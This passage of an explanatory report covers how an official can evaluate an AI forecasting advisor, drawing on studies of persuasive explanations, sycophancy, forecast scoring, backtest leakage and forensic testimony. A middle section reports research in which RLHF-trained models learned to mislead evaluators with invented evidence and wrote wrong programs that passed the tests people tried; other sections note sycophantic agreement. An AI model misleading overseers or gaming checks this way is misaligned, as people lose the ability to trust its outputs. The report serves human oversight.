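Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 57% of the reasoning traces. Yet the model that wrote the one-sided explanations had not produced the answers and was only defending ones it had been given. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were right. So if an official feels they understand the forecast, that is poor evidence that the forecast is sound.

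### How persuasive a wrong explanation can be

Arguments for wrong answers can make those answers seem more plausible, even on matters of common sense. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 questions from two commonsense tests, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. They had GPT-4o write arguments for and against a right and a wrong answer to each question, and collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Reading an argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's average rating by almost half a point on both tests.

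In the same experiment, two-sided explanations lowered people's ratings of right answers by about 0.7 points and hardly changed their ratings of wrong ones. The gap between the two shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on one test and from 1.9 to 1.5 on the other. This fits the poor results of two-sided explanations among people who already knew how to solve the exam problems. Someone who knows the answer has little to gain from hearing both sides and may come away with doubts. For example, if the official remembers that a hospital was closed for two winters, the official has no reason to ask the advisor to argue both sides of that question.

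Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people to rate their trust in an AI system's answers to 40 questions each. Most of the answers were deliberately wrong. Participants most often said they based their trust on the explanation, and those who did trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones. Those who relied on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers much less. People were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones on easy questions than on hard ones. Explanations for wrong answers were most convincing when they read like sober expert advice. The researchers had discarded the least convincing explanations, so an average explanation of a wrong answer would probably win less trust than these did.

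Calculations may have a similar effect. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, a 2025 paper on persuasive dialogue, 25 AI researchers compared several styles of argument. Their comments suggested that a visible calculation gave an argument "a sense of authority" even when they had not fully checked it. The advisor's odds of 7 to 3, multiplied and divided by 1.5, could also impress an official.

### Winning by the number of claims

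An advisor that answers follow-up questions can persuade people by the sheer amount it says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, AI models and human persuaders tried to change people's opinions on UK policy in written conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In the fourth experiment, an AI model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

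The AI models wrote 294 words per reply on average, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

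Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would come too late to help the official, who has to sign the lease or turn it down within weeks.

These models were told to persuade, and the county's advisor presumably was not. But an advisor can write long answers full of facts without intending to persuade anyone. The official could ask for only the few facts that would change the forecast most, in under 100 words. This would probably make the advice less persuasive, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether shorter answers help people judge what is true.

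### When explanations help

The exam experiment still gives officials some reason to consider explanations and not only the forecast. People who could not solve a problem were right 59% of the time with a reasoning trace and 47% without one. With 25 people per group this is weak evidence, but other research helps explain when an explanation is useful.

Palod and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help people and AI systems do better together than either would alone, and that an explanation is useful mainly when it lets the reader verify the answer. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, participants who used their own knowledge could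 check the explanation against it, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than those who had only the explanation.

The main difference seems to be whether an explanation gives the reader something to verify. The official can check "Demand exceeded capacity in seven of the last ten winters" against the hospitals' records. "The adjustment reflects well-established patterns in respiratory disease" may sound more expert, but it gives the official nothing specific to check.

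Checkable claims help only if the reader has time to check them and does so. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only claims that a fact-checker could look up, but nobody can look up 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation. For the official, checking means picking out the two or three claims on which the forecast depends and phoning someone about them before reading any further argument.

### What training for approval does to advisors

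The explanations an overseer reads usually come from a model that developers trained to please people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model to get higher predicted ratings. If raters can't always tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the training rewards both.

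In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more misleading when nobody intends it. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

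| Task and what the training rewarded | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the training, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, quotations picked to suit the answer, and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The evaluators could have checked these against the passage, but they had only three minutes. They used the full time on outputs from before and after the training, and spent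 slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

The programming result most resembles screening advisors by their methods. Evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write wrong programs that passed the tests people were likely to try. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%, but its mistake was easy to find.

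The same thing could happen to the eight questions an overseer asks about a method. Suppose a vendor trains its advisor on officials' reactions to stated methods. The advisor would learn to name its data sources, give a range and mention a rival explanation, because officials like these things. It could learn this without forecasting any better, and the next official could then infer less from a pass. This could happen without anyone at the vendor intending it, and the developers might be fooled too, since they also judge the model by reading what it writes.

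When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of seeming correct, the models gave more correct answers and misled people much less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore lies in what the training rewards, and a vendor that trains its advisor on how past forecasts turned out has less of it. The models were small and are now old. Evaluators might have done better with more than ten minutes, but a busy official may not have much longer.

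Later work suggests that choosing advisors by approval can do similar damage without any training. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were told to be agreeable to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pressing the model to change its answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%.

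The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions and 198 others use one to get feedback on emails. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the version without special instructions. A county that tried all four and kept the one its staff liked best would probably not choose the most accurate one. However, the emails people wrote with the accuracy-first version's help were no better or worse than the others. The accuracy tests also used different questions, so people may have been reacting to the version's manner without ever seeing it hold to a correct answer.

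Palod and colleagues also cite 2025 research by Ibrahim and others, who found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more likely to agree with users. A vendor's customer satisfaction figures therefore can't replace accuracy figures, and higher satisfaction may even accompany lower accuracy.

### Changing how the official reads the advice

Before opening the advice, the official could use the county's records to count the winters in which the hospitals ran out of beds, and write down a rough chance for this one. This is unlikely to be enough protection by itself. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, state their confidence, and then discuss five of the questions with an AI advisor. For some people, the advisor always argued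 for the wrong answer. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, it persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for an advisor that was always right. Without this feedback, the advisor that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

Everyone in these experiments recorded an answer first, so the experiments can't show whether doing so helped. They do show that people who have recorded an answer are still easy to mislead, particularly when they aren't sure of it, and the official won't be sure. The general idea of making people think before they see or accept advice has better support. A 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that designs of this kind can reduce overreliance on AI. The written estimate also lets the official check why they changed their mind. If they start at 50% and end at 70%, they can ask themselves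 which fact moved them, and go back towards 50% if they can name only the quality of the explanation.

**Asking for the case against** is the step researchers have tested most directly. Palod and colleagues' experiment had an encouraging but uncertain result, and Palta and colleagues' had a discouraging one. Together, the results suggest using this step for the parts of the forecast that the official can't judge alone, such as the vaccination adjustment. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a similar role for AI, in which a model gives doctors the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leaves the decision to them.

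The official will probably have to ask for objections, because a chatbot may not volunteer them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), about 500 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with help from an AI system. Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points among people who received feedback that always confirmed their guesses, and fell by 20.6 points among those who received feedback that contradicted their guesses. It rose by 5.4 points among people who used an ordinary GPT model, which was not reliably different from the rise in the group that was always confirmed.

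But an official can become less confident without becoming a better judge. The caveat "the data may be incomplete" applies to every forecast and shouldn't change the decision. The official can check a specific claim such as "two of the seven overflows happened while the largest hospital was closed", and should review the forecast if it is true.

An official who has no colleague to read the method without the forecast can ask the advisor for its data and rules first, and for the number only afterwards. Experiments showing that reviewers favour results they like are a good reason to do this, but they varied the result, not the reading order, so they don't show how much the new order would help. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, too, people saw the answer and the explanation together. Asking for the method first might also change the forecast, since Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking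 a model to explain itself can affect what it decides. The official can check this by asking the question in both orders, in separate conversations, and comparing the numbers.

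## Checking the method against its results

In 2008 a firearms examiner proposed to testify before Judge Jed Rakoff in New York that shell casings from a crime scene matched a gun found under the defendant's bed. Rakoff asked for the method's error rate, and the examiner said it was zero. As Skene recounts in *Up to the Courts* (2018), the judge asked how that could be, and the examiner said that every case he had testified in had ended in a conviction.

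A conviction doesn't show that the examiner was right, because his testimony helped cause it. If he had matched the casings to the wrong gun and the jury had believed him, he would have counted the case as a success. Skene contrasts such examiners with a car mechanic who replaces a fuel pump, tries to start the engine and learns at once if the diagnosis was wrong. People who compare fingerprints, firearms or bite marks rarely get such feedback from their ordinary work. A few laboratories now slip samples with known answers into the casework, although it is hard to keep examiners from recognizing them.

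A vendor of AI advice could make the same mistake by reporting that no county has run out of beds after following its advisor. Counties that lease extra beds will seldom run out, however bad the forecast was. To measure the advisor's error rate, the official needs an outcome that the advice could not affect, such as the number of patients who needed a bed. The official needs this outcome for every forecast the advisor made, not only those the vendor chooses to report.

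### Scoring a probability

The simplest error rate treats any forecast above 50% as a yes and counts the misses and false alarms. This discards most of what the advisor said, since 51% and 99% count the same. The usual alternative is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose the vendor hands over last October's forecasts for four other counties:

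| County | Forecast chance of overflow | Did demand exceed capacity? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| B | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| C | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| D | 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

The average is 0.195. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the advisor did a little better than a shrug.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards an advisor for reporting the probability it actually believes. An advisor that believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect to score 0.21 if it says 70%, 0.25 if it says 50%, and 0.30 if it says 100%.

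A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone who always forecasts the correct base rate b, the frequency of the event, will average a score of b(1 − b). In a county whose hospitals overflow one winter in twenty, always forecasting 5% scores 0.0475 with no skill. In the official's county, always forecasting 70% scores 0.21. A vendor that advertises an average of 0.10 may therefore have an excellent advisor or many easy counties, and the official should ask what always forecasting the base rate would have scored on the same cases.

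The advisor's two adjustments cancel out this October, so its forecast is the same as the simple rule's, and we can't tell from the coming winter whether the adjustments improve its forecasts.

Vendors may also report calibration. An advisor is well calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Paleka and colleagues use a papal election among 100 cardinals to explain why good calibration isn't enough. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the hundred wins, but hasn't helped anyone predict who the next pope will be.

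### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose the true chance of an overflow is 70% in half of all cases and 30% in the other half. A good advisor that forecasts the true chance in each case will average a Brier score of 0.21, while a mediocre one that always forecasts 50% will average 0.25, a gap of 0.04 per forecast.

Luck easily hides a gap of this size. When the likelier outcome happens, the good advisor scores 0.16 better than the mediocre one, and when it doesn't, 0.24 worse. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.18. Comparing two advisors takes a version of the earlier formula for repeated runs. If d is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of single differences, the official needs roughly

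n = 8 × (s / d)²

resolved forecasts, which here comes to about 170. The multiplier is 8 instead of 16 because both advisors forecast the same cases and s describes the difference between them.

| What the good advisor says, correctly | What the other advisor says | Average gap in Brier score | Resolved forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | Always 50% | 0.16 | About 20 |
| 70% or 30% | Always 50% | 0.04 | About 170 |
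| 70% or 30% | 60% or 40% | 0.01 | About 670 |

Ten winters in one county fall far short of this. Over ten forecasts, the good advisor in the middle row would finish ahead of the mediocre one about 65% of the time, level with it 20% of the time and behind it 15% of the time. A short record can still expose an advisor that is badly wrong, for example when three forecasts made with 95% confidence all fail.

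Adding other counties provides more forecasts, but their results are not independent because the counties share the same influenza season. Suppose the vendor supplies forecasts for 20 counties over eight winters, and the results of any two counties in the same winter have a correlation of 0.3. Statisticians would divide the 160 forecasts by 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, which leaves the equivalent of about 24 independent forecasts.

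Shared luck also lets a forecaster look skilled by gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a system asked in September 2024 about the politics of 2025. If it assumes that one party will win the presidential election and bases every other answer on that, it has about an even chance of an outstanding score. An honest forecaster who allows for both results will look ordinary either way. The winner of one 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. A vendor can gamble like this unintentionally. If it tests ten versions of its advisor over one mild winter and sells the best, it may be selling the version that always expects mild winters. The official should therefore ask for a separate score for each winter.

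### Why past questions flatter AI advisors

Few vendors will want to wait years for a track record. The quick alternative is a backtest, in which the advisor forecasts a past event using only what people knew at the time. This is fairly easy to arrange with a spreadsheet but hard with a language model, because its training data may include the outcome.

Paleka and colleagues found several ways for the answer to leak. Search engines often return later pages even when restricted to those from before a certain date, because websites change their pages without changing the dates on them. Even when the dates are correct, search results can hint at later events. When the researchers searched for Wuhan and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became world famous only after the pandemic began. A model's training data may also extend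 past its official cutoff. One version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no record of a meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the date and place, although it may have guessed them from earlier reports that a meeting was likely.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, and says that the answer is already known. The answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 10% of the questions in one published set of test questions were trivial for similar reasons. A vendor that collects past cases from news stories would create a related problem, because newspapers report on hospitals that run out of beds but not on those that cope.

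People often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is inconclusive. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers became known after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did noticeably better on the older questions, which auditors would treat as a sign of leakage. This can happen without leakage because a model knows more about the months just before its cutoff than about anything later, so its forecasts get worse as its knowledge becomes outdated.

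Zhang and Stadie also calculate how much a faint memory of the outcome can distort the score. If the memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest figure to the true outcome, the error shrinks to (1 − w) of what it was, and the Brier score, which is the squared error, shrinks to (1 − w)² of what it was. Suppose the hospitals overflowed one winter and the advisor's honest forecast would have been 40%, for a score of 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, cuts the score by three-quarters, to 0.09, and 70% doesn't look suspicious in the way that 100% would.

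On this model, the distortion is greatest for surprising outcomes that the training text covered heavily. The winter of 2020–21, one of the ten in the advisor's record, is a good candidate.

Leakage can be measured against a clean comparison, such as a similar model with an earlier cutoff, but this takes many questions. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) has the same difficulty with models that read central bank statements. A model trained on later commentary doesn't have to infer from a 2021 statement that inflation was about to rise, because its training data can include the rise. Economic series contain too few outcomes to reveal this leakage by comparing accuracy with and without the suspect model, and ten winters are also too few.

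The county can partly avoid this problem. Because the advisor stated its method as arithmetic, the hospital statistician can apply the rules by hand to each past winter, using only data from the winters before it. This tests the rules without involving the AI system, so any information the system has about how 2022 turned out can't affect the calculation. The test is still imperfect, because the advisor may have chosen to divide the odds by 1.5 after reading about those same winters. Only forecasts made before the outcome avoid the problem entirely, so the official has good reason to start filing them now, whatever happens with the lease.

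### Where AI forecasters stand

The best public evidence comes from contests on questions nobody can answer yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly runs tournaments between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

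The bots have plainly closed most of the gap, but these figures do not prove that the two teams are equally good. In the spring tournament, which had 99 questions in common, Metaculus gave a 95% confidence interval that ran from the bots being 4.87 points behind to 2.37 points ahead. With results that variable, detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,700 questions by the formula above.

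The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using a different test. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The comparison is less direct because the human scores date from 2024. Paleka and colleagues had also warned that an AI system could do well on this test by copying the odds from prediction markets. Metaculus, by contrast, hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

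None of this is evidence that the county's advisor is reliable, because it may be nothing like the ten best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer tournament into one team, that team lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question. The official should ask whether this version of the advisor has taken part in any such contest.

The version matters because records go out of date quickly. An official who judged bots by their mid-2025 results would have badly underrated those of 2026. A newer model isn't always better. Among Metaculus's own bots, the best one built on GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 in the spring and the best one built on GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, though the difference could be luck. If the vendor replaces the model every few months, the advisor may never collect 170 resolved forecasts under one version. The official then has to decide how much of the old record applies to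 the new version, which is much easier if the vendor runs both versions on the same live questions.

A good forecasting record is weaker evidence about forecasts with a longer range. Metaculus's spring questions covered events resolving within about five months, which is close to the time from October to the end of winter. The results would be much less useful to an official planning a new hospital wing for 2045. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) had to use judgments that experts made in 1988 and 1997 to score forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. It found that predictability tends to fall with time, but at different rates for different subjects. So a good five-month record is some evidence of skill at ten years, but nobody can say in general how much, and no current AI advisor has a 25-year record.

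### Checks that need no outcomes

Some faults show up before anything has happened. Related forecasts have to obey the rules of probability, and an advisor that breaks them must be wrong somewhere. For the county, the most useful rules are these:

- The chance of an overflow and the chance of no overflow add up to 100%.
- A shortfall of more than 100 beds cannot be likelier than a shortfall of more than 50.
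- The chance of a severe influenza season, multiplied by the chance of an overflow if the season is severe, equals the chance of both.
- The overall chance of an overflow is the average of its chances in a severe season and in a milder one, weighted by how likely each season is.

Suppose the official asks four questions in four separate conversations, so that the advisor can't adjust one answer to fit another. It puts the chance of an overflow at 70% and the chance of a severe season at 40%. It gives a 90% chance of an overflow if the season is severe, and 30% if it isn't. By the last rule, the overall chance should be

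0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

The advisor said 70%, but its other answers imply 54%. The official should average several runs of each question, as in the earlier tests, but a gap of 16 points is unlikely to disappear. The official can't tell from the arithmetic which of the four figures is wrong. The 70% would be right if the chance of a severe season were 67%, for instance, and the official can ask the state's influenza experts about that.

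Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into an automatic test. They measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee from it. If an advisor gives an overflow a 70% chance and no overflow a 45% chance, the gambler can sell it two tickets for a total of $1.15, one paying $1 if there is an overflow and the other paying $1 if there isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the gambler keeps 15 cents either way.

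The researchers tried this on eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, gave answers to more than half the pairs of opposite questions that were at least as inconsistent as assigning 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Systems with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. Of the individual rules, the multiplication rule predicted Brier scores best, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.92, while correlations for the rule about opposites ranged from −0.36 to 0.67. Part of the correlation probably exists because stronger models do better on most tasks, and the models tested are now old.

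Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. An advisor that answers 50% to every question satisfies the rules about opposites and weighted averages, even though its answers carry no information. It fails the multiplication rule, because half of a half is a quarter, and this may be one reason that rule was more informative. The county's advisor could also pass by lowering its forecast to 54%, which might be further from the truth than 70% was. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

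These checks are most valuable where no track record can exist. The same researchers published 3,000 such checks for forecasts about events up to 2028, and the official could check the plan for 2045 the same way. The checks can also catch faults that changing an input would miss, because an advisor can follow its stated method and still contradict itself.

### Whether good-looking methods predict accuracy

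Screening advisors by their methods is worthwhile only if those with better-looking methods also give better forecasts. Forecasting tournaments can test this directly, because many human forecasters write down their reasons and everyone eventually learns who was right.

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to analyze the reasons forecasters gave in several tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. One question was whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range in the summer of 2019. One forecaster speculated that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The second forecaster used a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens.

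The best forecasters used comparison classes more often, wrote more about the past, and gave more reasons that weighed opposing views against each other. Training and teamwork, which made forecasters more accurate, also made their written reasons more like those of the best forecasters.

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score 55,463 written forecast explanations on 60 features, such as use of statistics or oversimplification, and combined the scores into one rating. The rating's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters judged over a season.

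A correlation of 0.19 is real but small. If the ratings and accuracy scores both roughly follow a bell curve, the forecast with the better-rated explanation will be the more accurate of a random pair about 56% of the time. For two forecasters judged over many questions, the figure is about 67%. The official has only one forecast and one explanation, so the lower figure applies.

The ratings were better at identifying poor forecasters than at separating the best from the good. That suits a method screen fairly well, since its main purpose is to reject poor advisors. When a forecaster's earlier accuracy was available, it predicted their later accuracy better than the explanations did, but for a single forecast the explanation was the better predictor.

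Human readers' ratings of the same explanations were less closely correlated with accuracy than the software's were. For single forecasts, the correlation was 0.07 for the readers and 0.23 for the software. For forecasters, it was 0.40 and 0.50. One reason may be that the readers preferred longer explanations. The square root of word count had a correlation of 0.62 with their ratings but almost none with the accuracy of a forecast. In a second set of data, people matched the software on single forecasts but again did worse on forecasters.

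All of these explanations came from people, and comparable evidence for AI advisors is thin. The closest evidence is a survey in which Metaculus compared the methods reported by the makers of 48 bots with the bots' performance in the spring 2026 tournament. Because the survey tested makers' descriptions of whole systems, it can't show whether a bot's explanation of one forecast is a guide to that forecast. Metaculus also declined to treat the winning bot's published method as the cause of its success.

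The human result may also be weaker for AI advisors, because an AI may mention a comparison class only because someone told it to, whereas a person who thinks of one has shown a good habit. Metaculus gives nearly all of its own bots the same instructions, which are to state what will happen if nothing changes, describe one scenario that leads to a yes and one that leads to a no, and remember that the world usually changes slowly. Their explanations should therefore share several of the features that mark good human forecasters. Yet when Metaculus ranked 65 of these bots against one another, the best beat the rest by an average of 11.3 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 15. The bots differed mainly in their model and news source, which a reader of the explanations might never notice.

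### Rewarding the process or the result

Psychologists have studied a related question in humans, whether people make better judgments when they must answer for how they decide or for how things turn out. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates reported in 1996 that people who expected to justify their procedure made better judgments, while answering only for outcomes did not help and could hurt. Someone under pressure to be right, with no guidance on how, may just become anxious or erratic.

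A much longer experiment complicates this. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. Those in the process group expected the organizers to grade their written reasons against training guidelines and ignore their accuracy. Chang and colleagues concluded that answering for outcomes has lasting benefits when conditions are uncertain and keep changing. Feedback probably explains the difference. Over ten months, forecasters can learn which habits work and drop the others, even those the guidelines recommend, which they can't do in a short experiment.

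These experiments concern people who know they will be judged, so they apply to the vendor more than to the AI system. A county that renews the contract because the methods are well written encourages the vendor to write them well. It can encourage accuracy by paying for it, provided that it waits for enough results to tell skill from luck. In the first winter it has no results, so reviewing the method is its only way to hold the vendor accountable.

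### What laypeople do with a track record

People who overlook serious flaws in a study's design still respond to a plain count of mistakes. Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, asked a national sample of American adults to judge an invented criminal case that included a fingerprint match. They varied the examiner's score on a proficiency test, which uses prints whose source is known. The lower the score, the less weight people gave to the match, and this changed their view of the defendant's guilt.

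But people who heard nothing about the examiner's proficiency gave the match about as much weight as people who heard that the examiner was highly proficient. People also gave the match the same weight whether the examiner's mistakes were false matches or missed ones, although a false match can get an innocent person convicted. The official should not treat an advisor with no record as if it had a good one, and should consider which kind of mistake an advisor tends to make. Missed overflows leave patients without beds, while false alarms waste the cost of a lease.

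Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence*, ran two similar experiments, with 1,398 and 1,420 people. The evidence was a fingerprint on a robber's gun or a bite mark on a victim's arm. In some versions, the examiner had made no mistakes in the past year on blind tests, which were mixed into ordinary work without the examiner's knowledge. In others, the examiner had made six. Participants convicted least often when the examiner had made six mistakes, and less often still when that examiner was cross-examined, but they still convicted 65% of the time in one experiment and 71% in the other. In the second experiment but not the first, participants convicted more often when told the examiner had a perfect score than when told nothing about the examiner's proficiency.

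The scores changed people's opinion of the examiner but not of the method. That may be fair for fingerprints, where one examiner's carelessness is little evidence about the others. It makes less sense for an AI advisor, which applies the same method in every county that uses it, so six bad forecasts in other counties are evidence about the forecast the official is considering.

Crozier and colleagues also included an examiner who claimed to be highly proficient but offered no proof. That examiner won more convictions than the one with six documented mistakes. A vendor could reasonably conclude that boasting is safer than publishing a mediocre record, so an official who wants to see records has to give unsupported claims of accuracy no weight.

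Hearing about the method can also reduce the effect of hearing about errors. In two earlier experiments, *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2013) found that people gave a fingerprint match less weight when the examiner admitted that it could be mistaken. The admission had less effect when the examiner also described how examiners compare prints. The description didn't include how often examiners are wrong, but it seems to have reassured people anyway. An official who has both documents should therefore read the advisor's record before the account of the ten winters.

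## Getting help from opposing experts, independent reviewers and other AI systems

Several of the checks so far needed a hospital statistician, and the official may be able to get more expert help. In court, each side can hire an expert to criticize the other's, and a judge can appoint one who works for neither. Companies commission outside reviews of their own claims, and anyone can ask a second AI system to find fault with the first. The official must still decide how far to trust the helper. A helper is useful only if they object more often to bad advice than to good.

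### Opposing experts

The *Daubert* Court expected opposing evidence to help expose shaky testimony. Levett and Kovera, in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, tested this on mock jurors, who read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defense. The researchers varied how sound the expert's methods were and how the prosecution replied. Some jurors read no reply, some read ordinary testimony from an opposing expert, and some read testimony from an opposing expert who discussed the first expert's methods.

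Opposing experts made jurors skeptical of all the expert testimony. This suggests the experts didn't teach jurors about flaws, since jurors would then have discounted only the flawed testimony. Jurors also convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert discussed methods.

General doubt is a poor substitute for finding flaws, as some invented figures show:

| The official's situation | Sound advice accepted | Unsound advice accepted | Ratio |
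|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| With a critic who casts doubt on everything | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| With a critic who helps find flaws | 75% | 25% | 3 |

The first critic makes the official reject half the good advice they would otherwise have accepted. The advice they still accept is no more likely to be sound than before, even though the official looks more careful.

Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, found that opposing experts could greatly reduce the effect of fingerprint evidence. They gave 1,716 adults eligible for jury service a robbery case with different combinations of experts. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from the forensic statistics center that funded the work, gives the share who voted to convict:

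| Evidence | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% |
| Prosecution expert reports a match | 76% |
| Defense expert replies that such comparisons are subjective and can be wrong | 58% |
| Defense expert replies that this print is too poor to compare | 38% |
| Defense expert replies that the print is not the defendant's | 32% |

The prosecution's expert raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. A defense expert who only explained the general risk of error reversed about a third of that increase, and one who had examined the print and found it unusable reversed almost three-quarters. Mitchell told CSAFE that challenging the belief that forensic evidence is nearly infallible can work much better than restricting how examiners word their conclusions. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 relies partly on such restrictions.

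These results show that rebuttal experts persuade people, but they can't show that people judged the evidence better, because the prosecution's evidence was the same in every version that included it. A defense expert who was wrong about the print might have persuaded people just as well.

The effect also depended on which mistake people feared more. After hearing that the print was too poor to compare, people who thought a wrongful acquittal was worse than a wrongful conviction still put the chance that the defendant was the robber at 69% on average, while everyone else put it at about 55%. An official who dreads turning patients away might likewise dismiss a statistician who says that the records can't support a figure of 70%. That fear is a good reason to lease beds at a lower probability, but it doesn't change the probability itself.

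The official should ask any opposing expert to work on this forecast instead of commenting on forecasts in general. The objection that ten winters is a small sample applies to almost every county. It is more useful if the expert leaves out the two winters when the largest hospital was closed and reports that the starting figure fell from 70% to 63%. The official can take that result back to the advisor and confirm the closure with the hospital.

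### Experts whom the judge appoints

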